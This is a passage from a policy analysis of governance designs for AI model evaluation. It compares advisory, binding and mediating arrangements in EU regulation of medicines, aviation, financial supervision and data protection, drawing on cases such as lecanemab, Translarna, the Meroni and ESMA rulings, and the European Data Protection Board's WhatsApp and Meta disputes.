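This argument holds only if the regulator can verify a result and knows that the evaluator has one. AI testing meets those conditions only in part. A regulator with access to the model can rerun a benchmark or read the transcripts. It will have much more trouble telling whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether the evaluator ran ten tests and reported the three most alarming. It cannot check a forecast of how much real harm would follow from a given score. If the testing is classified, as the American process for cyber capabilities is, a foreign regulator may be unable to check anything.

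The cheap talk model therefore applies more to the evaluator's judgement than to the scores behind it. If an advisory evaluator publishes its test plan before it starts, regulators will notice when a listed test has no result, and can again infer something from the omission.

### Europe's medicines committee, 1975 to 1994

The European Community used non-binding opinions on medicines for two decades. It began harmonising national drug laws in 1965, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, but each country still licensed drugs itself. Under a 1975 directive, a company with a licence in one country could seek licences in at least five others through what became known as the multi-state procedure. Those countries were supposed to take the first licence into account. If one of them objected, the Committee for Proprietary Medicinal Products, on which national regulators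 sat, gave an opinion. Each country then made its own decision.

The European Commission counted only eight applications in the nearly four years up to September 1980. Drug makers complained that the conditions for starting the procedure were too restrictive and that the committee never heard the applicant. They wanted each country to recognise the others' licences. The consumers' representatives opposed this. They thought the committee had too little power to work effectively, and hoped it would gradually become a European registration bureau.

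The Commission largely sided with the drug makers and proposed mutual recognition, with the committee giving opinions only in disputed cases. The member states adopted a weaker revision in 1983, which reduced the minimum number of additional countries from five to two and gave companies a hearing but left the opinions non-binding.

Use of the procedure did grow. In October 1994, the committee adopted six multi-state opinions and 11 opinions under the concertation procedure, according to The Pharma Letter's *Euro CPMP Views Janssen Drug*. The concertation procedure, which dated from 1987, required a European assessment of biotechnology and other innovative drugs before countries decided whether to approve them. National regulators could ignore concertation opinions too.

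Feick (2002), in *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness*, concludes that the multi-state procedure led to little convergence in the final national decisions, even with heavier use. He gives no rate of disagreement, and he warns that even figures that look solid need careful handling because European drug regulation had a tradition of extreme secrecy and inconsistent record-keeping.

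The failure came even though the member states had, by the 1980s, detailed common rules on what a company must prove about a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. Regulators applying those rules to the same product still disagreed about whether it was good enough, and Feick adds that they distrusted how other countries applied the rules. Much of the problem was that regulators had different thresholds, as discussed in the previous section, and another opinion on the evidence could do little to change them.

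Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority helps explain the rest. National drug agencies had their own assessors, who could study the company's file themselves. The committee consisted of those assessors' colleagues, so it seldom knew much that they did not and therefore had little real authority.

Later events support this reading. In 1995 the EU replaced what EU Monitor describes as procedures "based on voluntary cooperation" between national authorities. Under a 1993 directive, disputes between countries over a licence now led to a single decision binding on those concerned. For many innovative drugs, the same committee began sending its opinions to the Commission. The opinions were still formally advisory, but Feick finds that they effectively determined the outcome. Unlike the national agencies, the Commission had no large scientific staff to second-guess them.

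Feick thinks the advisory years were useful because they got national regulators used to discussing drugs with each other in a common professional language. He doubts that the later European procedures could have worked without that. For AI, this suggests that an advisory evaluator could be worth creating even if governments expect to replace it with something stronger.

### The Joint Aviation Authorities

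In 1970 several European aviation regulators began writing common airworthiness requirements for large aircraft and engines, partly because companies in different countries were building the Airbus together. The group later became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), whose members signed a cooperation agreement in Cyprus in 1990.

The JAA could not license an aircraft. When a manufacturer applied for joint certification, a team of specialists from the national authorities examined the design. The JAA then recommended that its members issue type certificates, which confirm that a design meets the safety requirements, and each national authority issued its own.

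This arrangement avoided one of the main weaknesses of the multi-state procedure. The medicines committee entered a dispute after one country had granted a licence and another had objected, so both had positions to defend. The aviation authorities investigated together before any of them had decided, and judged the design against requirements they had written jointly. That left less room for distrust and probably narrowed the differences in how strict each wanted to be. One result was that the Boeing 777 completed American and joint European certification on the same day in April 1995.

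The JAA's weakness was that it had no legal power to make members follow its recommendations. From 1992, European law made some of its technical requirements compulsory, but national authorities still applied them and could interpret them differently or add their own conditions. A manufacturer with a favourable recommendation still needed a separate certificate from each country. It could not be certain in advance that every authority would follow the recommendation, and it paid for the extra procedures even if they all did.

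The EU therefore moved the certification of most aircraft designs to a new agency that could issue the certificates itself. The agency began work in September 2003, and the JAA closed in 2009. The JAA's advice had carried far more weight with regulators than the medicines committee's ever did, but governments replaced the JAA because the industry needed one answer it could legally rely on.

### Comply or explain

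EU financial supervision takes a middle course. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created three supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. They issue guidelines to national supervisors on how to apply EU financial law. Under Article 16 of the authorities' founding regulations, a national supervisor has two months to state whether it complies or intends to comply with a guideline. If it does not, it must give the authority its reasons. The authority must then publicly disclose that the supervisor is not complying, and may also publish the reasons.

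The guidelines remain advisory because a supervisor may still lawfully refuse to follow them, but refusing now takes some work and attracts attention. The duty to give reasons would be especially useful for AI, because an explanation can show whether a regulator doubts the evaluator's evidence, must apply a different legal test, or accepts more risk.

The European authorities publish tables showing each country's answer. The answers are easy to count, but they don't show how closely a supervisor follows a guideline. One that answers "complies" is stating what it does or intends to do, and may still enforce the guideline weakly. Another may openly refuse one paragraph but follow the rest more carefully than its neighbours do.

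Courts can review this kind of advice indirectly. When the French banking supervisor announced that it would comply with European guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products, the French banks' association challenged the announcement in a national court. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that the guidelines were not binding, so the banks could not have asked it directly to annul them, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. An AI developer might use the same route if an EU regulator adopted a central evaluator's advice, but not if a regulator outside the EU did.

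Publicity puts little pressure on a supervisor whose refusal is popular at home. In December 2015 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines that would have applied the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses to all banks, including small ones. The two British supervisors announced in February 2016 that they would follow all of the guidelines except that requirement. They gave their reasons publicly and met their legal duty. The British government had opposed the cap from the start. In October 2023, after Britain had left the EU, the supervisors abolished the cap for large banks too.

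## Binding central decisions and who has the final say

The British supervisors could reject the European rule on bonuses because they had the final say. A binding central decision takes that choice away from national regulators, but more than one central body may be involved in making it. Someone has to assess the product, decide whether companies may sell it, and enforce that decision. If the law gives these jobs to different bodies, the one with the final say may know much less about the product than the one that advises it.

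### The centralised medicines procedure

For many innovative drugs, a company needs a single licence from the European Commission, which is valid in every EU country. According to the European Commission's *Authorisation procedures*, this route is compulsory for biotechnology products, drugs for rare diseases, and new active substances against AIDS, cancer, diabetes or neurodegenerative disorders. It works as follows:

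1. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, the renamed successor of the advisory committee in the previous section, has 210 days to assess the drug. The clock stops while the company answers questions.
2. The committee adopts an opinion for or against a licence. A company that dislikes the opinion can ask for a re-examination, which different committee members lead.
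3. EMA sends the final opinion to the Commission within 15 days, and the Commission has another 15 to draft a decision. If the draft differs from the opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation of the reasons, under the amended article that EU Monitor reproduces.
4. The draft goes to a Standing Committee of government representatives, who have 22 days to comment on its substance.
5. The Commission adopts the decision, normally within 67 days of the opinion.

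The governments' vote in the fourth step is a check on the draft. It passes if a qualified majority supports it, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission cannot yet adopt it but can take it to an appeal committee, where governments vote again and only a qualified majority against the draft can stop it. A large minority of countries can therefore delay a licence but cannot block it.

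National authorities do most of the enforcement, inspecting factories and removing illegal products from sale. The Commission can also fine companies that break the conditions of a central licence.

### Lecanemab and Translarna

Two disputed medicines show how much the Commission's final say matters in practice. Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, slightly slows early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In the main trial, which had 1,795 participants, scores on an 18-point dementia scale worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with a placebo. In July 2024 the committee decided that this benefit did not outweigh the risks.

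The manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, who face the highest risk. Without them, the share of treated patients with fluid build-up in the brain fell from 12.6% to 8.9%. In November the committee recommended a licence for the narrower group (EMA, 2024).

Instead of adopting this opinion straight away, the Commission asked the committee whether newer safety information changed its view and whether the wording of the safety measures was clear enough. The committee left its opinion unchanged in February 2025. It had reached that opinion by a majority vote but reaffirmed it by consensus, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Marketing authorisation for lecanemab for the treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* (2025), a letter complaining to the Commission about the delay.

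The Pharma Letter's *EC refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee* (2025) reported on April 1 that the Commission had referred the case to the appeal committee after discussion in the Standing Committee. Under the voting rules, this referral means the draft had not won a qualified majority among the member governments. The Commission authorised lecanemab on April 15, five months after the EMA committee's opinion.

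Translarna is a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2014 the Commission gave it a conditional licence, which lets a company sell a drug while it gathers missing evidence. Two later trials did not confirm that it worked. In the second, the distance patients could walk in six minutes fell by about 82 metres with the drug and 90 with a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. In September 2023 and again in January 2024, the committee recommended against renewing the licence.

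In May 2024 the Commission asked the committee to reconsider, partly because of additional data from outside the trials, according to EMA's *Translarna*. The committee reached the same conclusion in June, and again after the company requested another re-examination. The Commission accepted the negative opinion in March 2025. However, it indicated that individual countries could allow continued use under exceptions in EU medicines law, according to Fidelity's *European Commission Declines To Renew Marketing Authorization Of Translarna Duchenne Muscular Disorder*.

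In both cases the committee kept its conclusion and the Commission eventually adopted it, so the committee effectively decided the scientific question. But the Commission controlled the timing. The manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics (2024), announced that Translarna would stay on the market while the committee reconsidered, and the drug stayed on the market for 14 months after the January 2024 opinion. A delay that long would matter much more for a frontier model, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

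Outright departures from the committee's opinions seem to be very rare, although there appears to be no official count. The trade press considered even the request on lecanemab unusual. BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called it "an uncommon move", and Moran's *Leqembi review stalls again at European regulator* (2025) said the Commission "did not as usual nod through" the recommendation. For comparison, EMA recommended 114 medicines for approval in 2024 alone.

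In 2012 the Commission went against the committee's advice and refused a licence for Orphacol, a treatment for rare liver disorders. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013, and the Commission licensed the drug two months later.

The courts have also made it hard to justify departing from a scientific opinion. In a 2002 case that Pfizer brought over antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance held that an institution that rejects such an opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The Commission doesn't have a large scientific staff to write those reasons, so its only realistic option is usually to ask the committee to reconsider.

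### The reform of EU medicines law

The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on November 25, 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). The main regulation still needs to be signed and published, and enters into force 20 days after publication (CursDeGuvernare, *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*). Most of it should apply from late 2028, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department.

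Under the reform's compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the agency still assesses and the Commission still decides, but their powers change. The Commission may return an opinion to the agency "in duly justified cases", which gives requests like those on lecanemab and Translarna a clearer legal basis. The Commission will also select the representatives of patients and health professionals on the committee that advises it.

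The committee also gains the power to consider evidence from outside the company's application and to end an assessment if the company does not fix seriously inadequate data. Its normal time limit falls from 210 days to 180, which is still at least three times as long as the American AI Security Act would allow for testing a model.

### Aircraft designs

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which took over from the Joint Aviation Authorities, both assesses aircraft designs and decides whether to certify them. When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, EASA first sets the requirements the design must meet. It starts from published specifications and adds special conditions for features they do not cover. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies through analysis, ground tests and test flights, while EASA concentrates its checks on the riskiest parts.

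If the design passes, EASA issues the certificate without a Commission decision or a vote by governments. National authorities issue a separate airworthiness certificate for each aircraft on their registers and oversee most airlines. If a design later proves unsafe, EASA can order changes or suspend its certificate.

This arrangement avoids the gap between formal and real authority found in medicines regulation, because the people who studied the design make the decision. It is also quicker, since no one has to explain the case to a second body. The drawback is that no second body can ask EASA to reconsider before it issues a certificate.

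### How much discretion an agency may have

One reason the EU has not given EMA the same power is a 1958 judgment about a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal for steelmakers. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, ran the scheme but left much of the work to two bodies set up under Belgian private law, which calculated what each company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won.

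The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. An institution may not delegate a wide discretion that lets the other body make economic policy, because that would transfer responsibility to people the treaty had not given it to. A delegated power must also remain subject to the conditions that would apply if the institution used it itself, such as the duty to give reasons.

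Checking an aircraft against technical specifications fits this rule fairly easily. Deciding whether a drug's slowing of memory loss justifies its risk of brain bleeding fits less well, which helps explain why the Commission signs medicines licences. But the two cases differ less than this suggests, because EASA must also use judgement when it writes special conditions for a new kind of aircraft, and the Commission adds little political judgement by signing if it nearly always follows the committee.

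In 2014 the Court allowed agencies wider powers in C-270/12, a case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the three financial authorities discussed in the previous section. A 2012 regulation let ESMA restrict short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. ESMA could restrict investors directly, even if their national supervisor disagreed. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the power, arguing among other things that it gave ESMA too much discretion.

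The Court disagreed. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability that had cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider whether its measure would significantly reduce the threat and whether the harm to markets would be disproportionate. It also had to consult another EU body and review the measure at least every three months. The Court found these limits precise enough for judges to enforce. It also noted that EU legislators had created ESMA, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

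An EU agency could therefore probably hold a binding power over AI models if legislation set out the dangers, the evidence required and the limits on its response. A general power to ban any model it considered too risky would be much easier to challenge. Detailed criteria have a drawback for AI, though, because tests go out of date quickly. If legislators fix a score that triggers a ban, developers may soon build models that make the test meaningless. But an agency that can change the score whenever it likes is close to making the policy itself.

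### The final say and the competent court

Which court can hear a challenge depends on who has the final say. The leading EU case, C-219/17, involved Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, and Fininvest, his family's holding company. Fininvest owned about 30% of the financial group Mediolanum. After a court convicted Berlusconi of tax fraud, the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest in 2014 to sell most of its stake. Italy's highest administrative court annulled that order in March 2016.

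By then a merger had turned the stake into shares in the group's bank, and supervisors treated this as a new acquisition that needed approval. Under EU banking law, the national supervisor examines such an acquisition and proposes a decision, but the European Central Bank (ECB) decides. The Bank of Italy proposed refusing approval, and the ECB did so in October 2016.

Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision in the EU's General Court. They also challenged the Bank of Italy's part in it before the Italian courts, arguing that it defied the earlier Italian judgment. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the Italian courts could not hear the Italian case, because the ECB alone had the power to decide and the Bank of Italy's proposal did not bind it. Only the EU courts could therefore review the decision, including any flaws in the national steps that led to it. If the proposal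 had been binding, the Italian courts would have reviewed it.

Giving a single court jurisdiction prevents contradictory judgments, but it does not guarantee a quick decision. The Court of Justice annulled the ECB's refusal in September 2024, nearly eight years after the ECB issued it and more than a year after Berlusconi's death.

The same principle lets judges review the scientific advice behind a medicines decision. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal of a drug other than Translarna because of problems with EMA's use of outside experts. EMA explains that it then convened a new expert group for Translarna.

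| | New medicines | Aircraft designs | Large stakes in banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | EMA's committee | EASA | National supervisor, then the ECB |
| Who decides | Commission, after governments vote | EASA | ECB |
| Who enforces | Mainly national authorities; the Commission can fine | EASA and national authorities | ECB and national supervisors |
| Where a company sues | General Court | EASA's appeal board, then the General Court | General Court |

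An AI developer could challenge a single binding ban within the EU in one court case instead of a separate case in each country. Outside a shared legal order, the developer might have no court to go to, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. A treaty that gave an evaluator the final say would therefore also have to create a way to challenge its decisions.

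### Objections to a central final say

If a central body wrongly clears a dangerous product and its decision is binding, no other regulator can stop it. Defenders of binding decisions can reply that separate regulators often make the same mistakes anyway. The American aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and others, including EASA, accepted the design without finding the fault that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths, although no world body had ordered them to accept it. After the crashes, EASA did its own review before it let the aircraft fly again, which suggests that regulators need the capacity to check each other even when they normally share work.

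A central body can also build a second review into its own procedure, but the rules for that review affect which errors become more common. Suppose the body wrongly clears 5% of unsafe models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If a second team with the same error rates independently re-examines every refusal and has the final say, wrongful refusals fall to 1%. But unsafe models also get a second chance, so wrongful clearances rise to 9.75%. EMA's procedure has this bias because only the company can ask for a re-examination, and it has no reason to contest an approval. If both teams had to agree before clearing a model, wrongful clearances would fall to 0.25%, but wrongful refusals would rise to 19%.

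Another objection is that companies need to win over only one body. EMA gets most of its money from company fees. It also struggles to find independent experts on rare diseases, because many specialists work on the drugs. The reform lets such experts submit observations but keeps them out of the discussion and the decision. An AI evaluator would face a similar shortage, since many of the best testers have worked for the developers.

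The usual reply is that a developer facing many regulators can look for the weakest one, and needs only that one if a single clearance makes a model available worldwide. Journalists and researchers can also watch one body more closely than thirty, especially if it must publish its reasons. Separating the assessor from the decider adds some protection, but less than it appears to, because the Commission nearly always follows EMA's committee. A company that captured the committee would rarely need to capture the Commission as well.

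The objection that voters cannot remove whoever makes the decision is harder to answer. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but it is unlikely to do so over one product. Governments can vote on medicines decisions, although an outvoted country is still bound by the result.

The best reply is that a central licence can leave some decisions to national governments. EU countries still decide what they will pay for a centrally licensed medicine and whether their health systems will offer it. In March 2021 more than a dozen of them paused AstraZeneca's centrally licensed covid vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. EMA concluded within days that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed, but Denmark permanently dropped the vaccine from its programme. A central clearance for an AI model could similarly let each government keep the model out of its hospitals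 and ministries. But that would not satisfy a government that wanted to stop its citizens from using the model at all.

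## Mediation between national regulators who disagree

Mediation starts after national regulators have taken different positions, when a third body tries to bring them to an agreement. A central licence, by contrast, settles the question before they can disagree about it. If the talks fail, some mediators can only recommend a solution, which either side may reject, while others can impose a binding one.

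An example shows how this power changes the talks. Two regulators are deciding how strictly to treat a product, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lenient one wants 0.2, the strict one wants 0.8, and each one's loss is the distance between the result and the level it wanted. If the mediator can only advise, a regulator that refuses to settle keeps its own rule at home. Its only loss comes from the disagreement itself, such as complaints from companies or harm that crosses the border. If that loss is 0.1 for each, the lenient regulator will accept at most 0.3 and the strict one at least 0.7, so they can't agree. They could agree only if their losses from disagreement added up to at least 0.6, the distance between the levels they want.

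Now suppose the mediator can impose one figure on both regulators, both expect it to choose 0.7, and each loses another 0.05 in time and staff if the procedure goes ahead. The lenient regulator would lose 0.55 in total, so it will accept any settlement up to 0.75. The strict one would lose 0.15, so it will accept anything down to 0.65. They can settle anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75 without a ruling. They are likely to need a ruling only if they predict it differently. If the lenient regulator expects 0.4 and the strict one expects 0.8, the lenient one will accept no more than 0.45 and the strict one no less than 0.75.

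So a binding mediator should get most of its cases early on, before regulators can guess what it will decide. Experience in medicines and data protection roughly fits this prediction, but financial supervisors have hardly used binding mediation at all.

### Medicines

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), 90% of medicines, mainly generics, enter the EU market with national licences rather than through the centralised procedure. A company that wants to sell such a drug in several countries chooses one of them, the reference member state, to assess it. If that country has already licensed the drug, the others have 90 days to recognise the licence. Since a 2004 reform, a company with no licence yet can use the "decentralised procedure", in which all the countries work from the reference country's draft assessment.

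Another country can refuse only if it sees a "potential serious risk to public health". Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications via the mutual recognition and decentralised*, procedures, give the official definition, which requires a significant probability that a serious hazard from the drug will affect public health. The dispute then goes through three stages:

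1. A coordination group of national representatives has 60 days to reach a consensus.
2. If it fails, the case goes to EMA's human medicines committee, which has another 60 days and can decide by majority.
3. The Commission turns the committee's opinion into a binding decision, and the countries have 30 days to bring their licences into line with it.

Countries that did not object can license the drug at the company's request without waiting for the committee, on the understanding that they will change or revoke the licence if the final decision requires it. Approvals can therefore differ between countries for months while the procedure runs.

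Ebbers and colleagues counted the procedures that finished between 2006 and 2013:

| Stage | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All applications in several countries | 10,392 | |
| Referred to the coordination group | 377 | |
| Settled in the group | 272 | 239 approved, 33 refused or withdrawn |
| Sent on to EMA's committee | 105 | 68 approved, 37 refused |

Only about 1% of applications needed a central ruling. The share that got as far as the coordination group fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Ebbers and colleagues think both companies and regulators learned. Companies may have submitted better applications or withdrawn doubtful ones sooner, while regulators had a growing body of past rulings and guidance on what counts as a serious risk.

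The fall is partly due to companies switching from the mutual recognition procedure to the decentralised one, which most had done by 2008. Countries sent 8.6% of mutual recognition cases to the group but only 1.8% of decentralised ones. One likely reason for the difference is that, under mutual recognition, the reference country has already granted a licence and is reluctant to change it. The Joint Aviation Authorities' shared examinations avoided this problem.

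Central rulings now seem to be very rare. The European Medicines Agency (2026) lists only one such dispute reaching its committee in 2025, over a melatonin product called Melatomed, and the committee finished in 56 days. It is harder to tell how many disputes the coordination group still settles, because its public tracking table, on HMA's *CMDh-Referrals* page, ends in November 2014.

Some minor disputes are referred despite the public health test. In 40 of the 377 referrals, the objection was regulatory or procedural, and 30 of those concerned the wording of the official product information. Doctors rely on that wording for doses and warnings, so it can affect safety, but only two of the 40 applications failed, compared with a third of those where the objection was to the design of the clinical studies.

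Official counts also miss disputes that end because the company gives up. In a survey by Ebbers and colleagues, companies reported on 208 procedures, of which 11% failed before any referral and only 5% reached the coordination group. The survey is weak evidence, since only 16 of 58 companies replied and the generics association declined to take part, but it suggests that an objection can keep a product off the market without a mediator deciding whether the objection was sound.

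### Financial supervision

The three European supervisory authorities, which also issue the comply-or-explain guidelines, can mediate between national supervisors under Article 19 of their founding regulations. An authority sets a time limit for conciliation. If the supervisors still disagree, it can order them to act or refrain from acting to comply with EU law. If a supervisor ignores the order, the authority can in some cases address a decision directly to the bank or other firm.

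Bank capital requirements show how mediation works. When a bank has its parent company in one country and a subsidiary in another, the supervisors have four months to agree on how much capital the group and its parts must hold. Any supervisor can refer a disagreement to the European Banking Authority, but only during those four months. The authority then has one month to decide. A panel proposes a solution, and the heads of the national supervisors vote on it. The proposal needs a simple majority overall, among countries inside the EU's banking union, and among those outside it.

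The authorities have hardly ever imposed a result under this article since they opened in 2011. One explanation is that if the four months pass without an agreement or a referral, the parent's supervisor sets the requirement for the group and the subsidiary's supervisor sets it for the subsidiary. Each keeps control of the part it cares about most, so neither has much reason to risk an adverse ruling. In practice, the arrangement works much like the advisory case in the example above, even though the law provides for a binding result.

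Supervisors also have to work together for years. A supervisor that takes another to the European authority may need its help with a different bank the next month, and the people who vote on the dispute are colleagues too. The law adds obstacles. Article 19 originally covered only disagreements that other EU legislation had specifically opened to mediation. A government can also object under Article 38 that a decision interferes with its public finances, which suspends the decision and may bring in the Council of Ministers.

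The European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area in late 2014, so there are also fewer supervisors to disagree. A dispute that once divided the German and Italian supervisors may now be an internal matter for the ECB.

A more favourable explanation for the low number of rulings, which fits the number as well as avoidance does, is that the threat of a ruling makes supervisors settle. In medicines, the number of referrals that the coordination group settles helps distinguish the two explanations, but financial supervisors can let a disagreement lapse into separate decisions without any outsider counting it. A reform adopted in 2019 addressed part of this problem by requiring supervisors to notify the European authority when they fail to reach a required agreement. The EU's need to add this duty suggests that avoidance at least partly explains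 the low number of rulings.

### Data protection

The GDPR gives supervisors much less room to avoid a ruling. If a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's data protection authority leads on cases that cross borders. For Meta, TikTok and many other technology companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. (OpenAI had none when Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, so this procedure did not apply.)

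The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", meaning that it disputes whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed action is lawful, and shows that the draft would create significant risks for people's rights. The lead authority must either revise its draft to meet the objection or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit.

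Under Article 65, the Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it does not reach that majority, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. No authority may adopt its own decision on the disputed points in the meantime. The lead authority then has a month to issue the company a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

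In late 2018, Ireland's data protection regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data (De Bandt, *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges of EDPB decisions*). In December 2020, it sent the other national authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected, and the Irish regulator referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board in June 2021.

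The Board found additional breaches. It also ruled that Ireland had to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group when setting the fine, and make the fine reflect all the breaches instead of only the most serious one. The Board left the amount to Ireland, which recalculated the fine under these instructions and arrived at €225 million. WhatsApp got three months to comply instead of six. The Board's part took about eight weeks of a case that lasted almost 33 months.

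From November 2020 to August 2023 the Board adopted nine decisions of this kind, eight of them on Irish drafts. It often made the outcome stricter. In a case about Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States, the Irish draft contained no fine. The Board required one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

Later Irish drafts were severe from the start. Other authorities raised no objections to the drafts that led to fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in October 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in May 2025. The bargaining example predicts this change, because a lead authority that expects the Board to tighten a lenient draft has reason to write a stricter one. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the authorities may have found these breaches easier to agree on.

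### Court rulings on the Board's powers

The Board can also order a lead authority to investigate further. In 2018, people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data, according to McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System*. In its draft decisions, the Irish regulator accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. In December 2022 the Board rejected that view for Facebook and Instagram. In all three cases it also ordered the Irish regulator to investigate matters the regulator had left out, including whether the companies used sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions.

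Ireland carried out the rest of the rulings but challenged this instruction in the General Court. It argued that the Board could settle a dispute over a draft but could not tell an independent authority what to investigate. In January 2025 the court dismissed all three cases. The court held that the Board can order further investigation "if there are gaps or insufficient analysis in the original decision", RTÉ reported. It also made Ireland pay the Board's costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025).

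The ruling makes binding mediation harder to avoid. If the Board could rule only on what a lead authority had chosen to investigate, the lead could keep a difficult question from the other authorities by never examining it. A mediator for AI models would face the same problem if the regulator in the developer's home country had tested a model for cyber capabilities but not for help with biological weapons. But using this power is slow. Nearly seven years after the complaints, the court had decided only that Ireland must investigate part of them.

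Companies were unsure where to contest a Board decision. When WhatsApp sued over the 2021 ruling, the General Court declared the case inadmissible because the Board had addressed its decision to the authorities and Ireland had imposed the fine. In February 2026 the Court of Justice overturned that order and sent the case back for a ruling on the merits. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), explains that the Board's decision was of direct concern to WhatsApp. Business Recorder quotes the judges as finding that the decision changed the company's legal position "without leaving any discretion to its addressees".

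In the Berlusconi case only the final act was binding, so one EU court could review the whole procedure. Here the Board binds the lead authority on the disputed points, and the lead authority decides the rest. A company may therefore have to challenge the Board's decision in the EU courts in Luxembourg and the final decision in a national court. WhatsApp waited four and a half years to learn whether it could challenge the Board's decision.

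### The new procedural regulation

The Board's own deadlines are short, but the GDPR sets no general time limit on the investigation that comes before them. *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, by the law firm Matheson, describes criticism of slow complaint handling and of procedures that differ from country to country. The EU adopted a regulation to deal with both problems on November 26, 2025, according to *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026).

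The procedural rules for enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation give authorities common criteria for admitting complaints and normally 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The lead authority must also send the others a summary of the main issues early on, so that they can dispute the scope of an investigation before it ends. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an electronic case file will give the other authorities more information on which to base objections.

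These changes should prevent some disputes like the one over Meta's sensitive data, which reached a critical point four years after the complaints. But they apply only to investigations that authorities open after April 2, 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.

### The Board's opinion on AI models

The Board can also give its view before a dispute starts. In September 2024 Ireland asked it for an opinion on AI models, at a time when several companies wanted to train models on Europeans' posts and the authorities had no common position. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. It dealt with three questions:

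- When is a model anonymous, so that the GDPR does not apply to it? The Board rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify people from the model or extract their data through prompts, and authorities have to check this case by case.
- Can a developer train a model without people's consent, on the ground of its "legitimate interest"? It can if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary to achieve it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. What people could reasonably expect matters, and so do safeguards such as a way to opt out.
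- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, can anyone lawfully use it? If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. If it still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it.

The opinion gives authorities a common set of questions but leaves much of the judgment to each of them. Two authorities could follow it carefully and still disagree about whether an opt-out form was easy enough to find or how small the chance of extracting someone's data must be.

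Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by European adults was an early test. Ireland's regulator let the plan go ahead in May 2025 after Meta changed its notices and objection forms. Hamburg's authority had begun an urgent procedure against the training, but dropped it that month after a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta. It cited the value of a common European approach. The opinion may have helped prevent a split, but the court's refusal probably mattered more to Hamburg.

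Opinion 28/2024 is advisory, but if an authority does not follow it, another authority or the Commission can bring the matter to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision under Article 65 of the GDPR. This gives authorities a reason to follow the opinion beyond the quality of its arguments.

### Why regulators use mediation or avoid it

The three systems differ most in what happens when regulators fail to agree:

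| | Medicines | Finance (capital requirements) | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the central body | The coordination group's failure to agree | A supervisor's request | The lead authority's refusal to accept an objection |
| Time for its decision | 60 days for EMA's committee, then the Commission's procedure | One month | One month, or two in complex cases, plus two weeks |
| Who votes | Committee members, then governments | National supervisors | National data protection authorities |
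| If no one involves it | Not an option once the group has failed | Each supervisor decides for its own part | The lead authority has to accept the objection |

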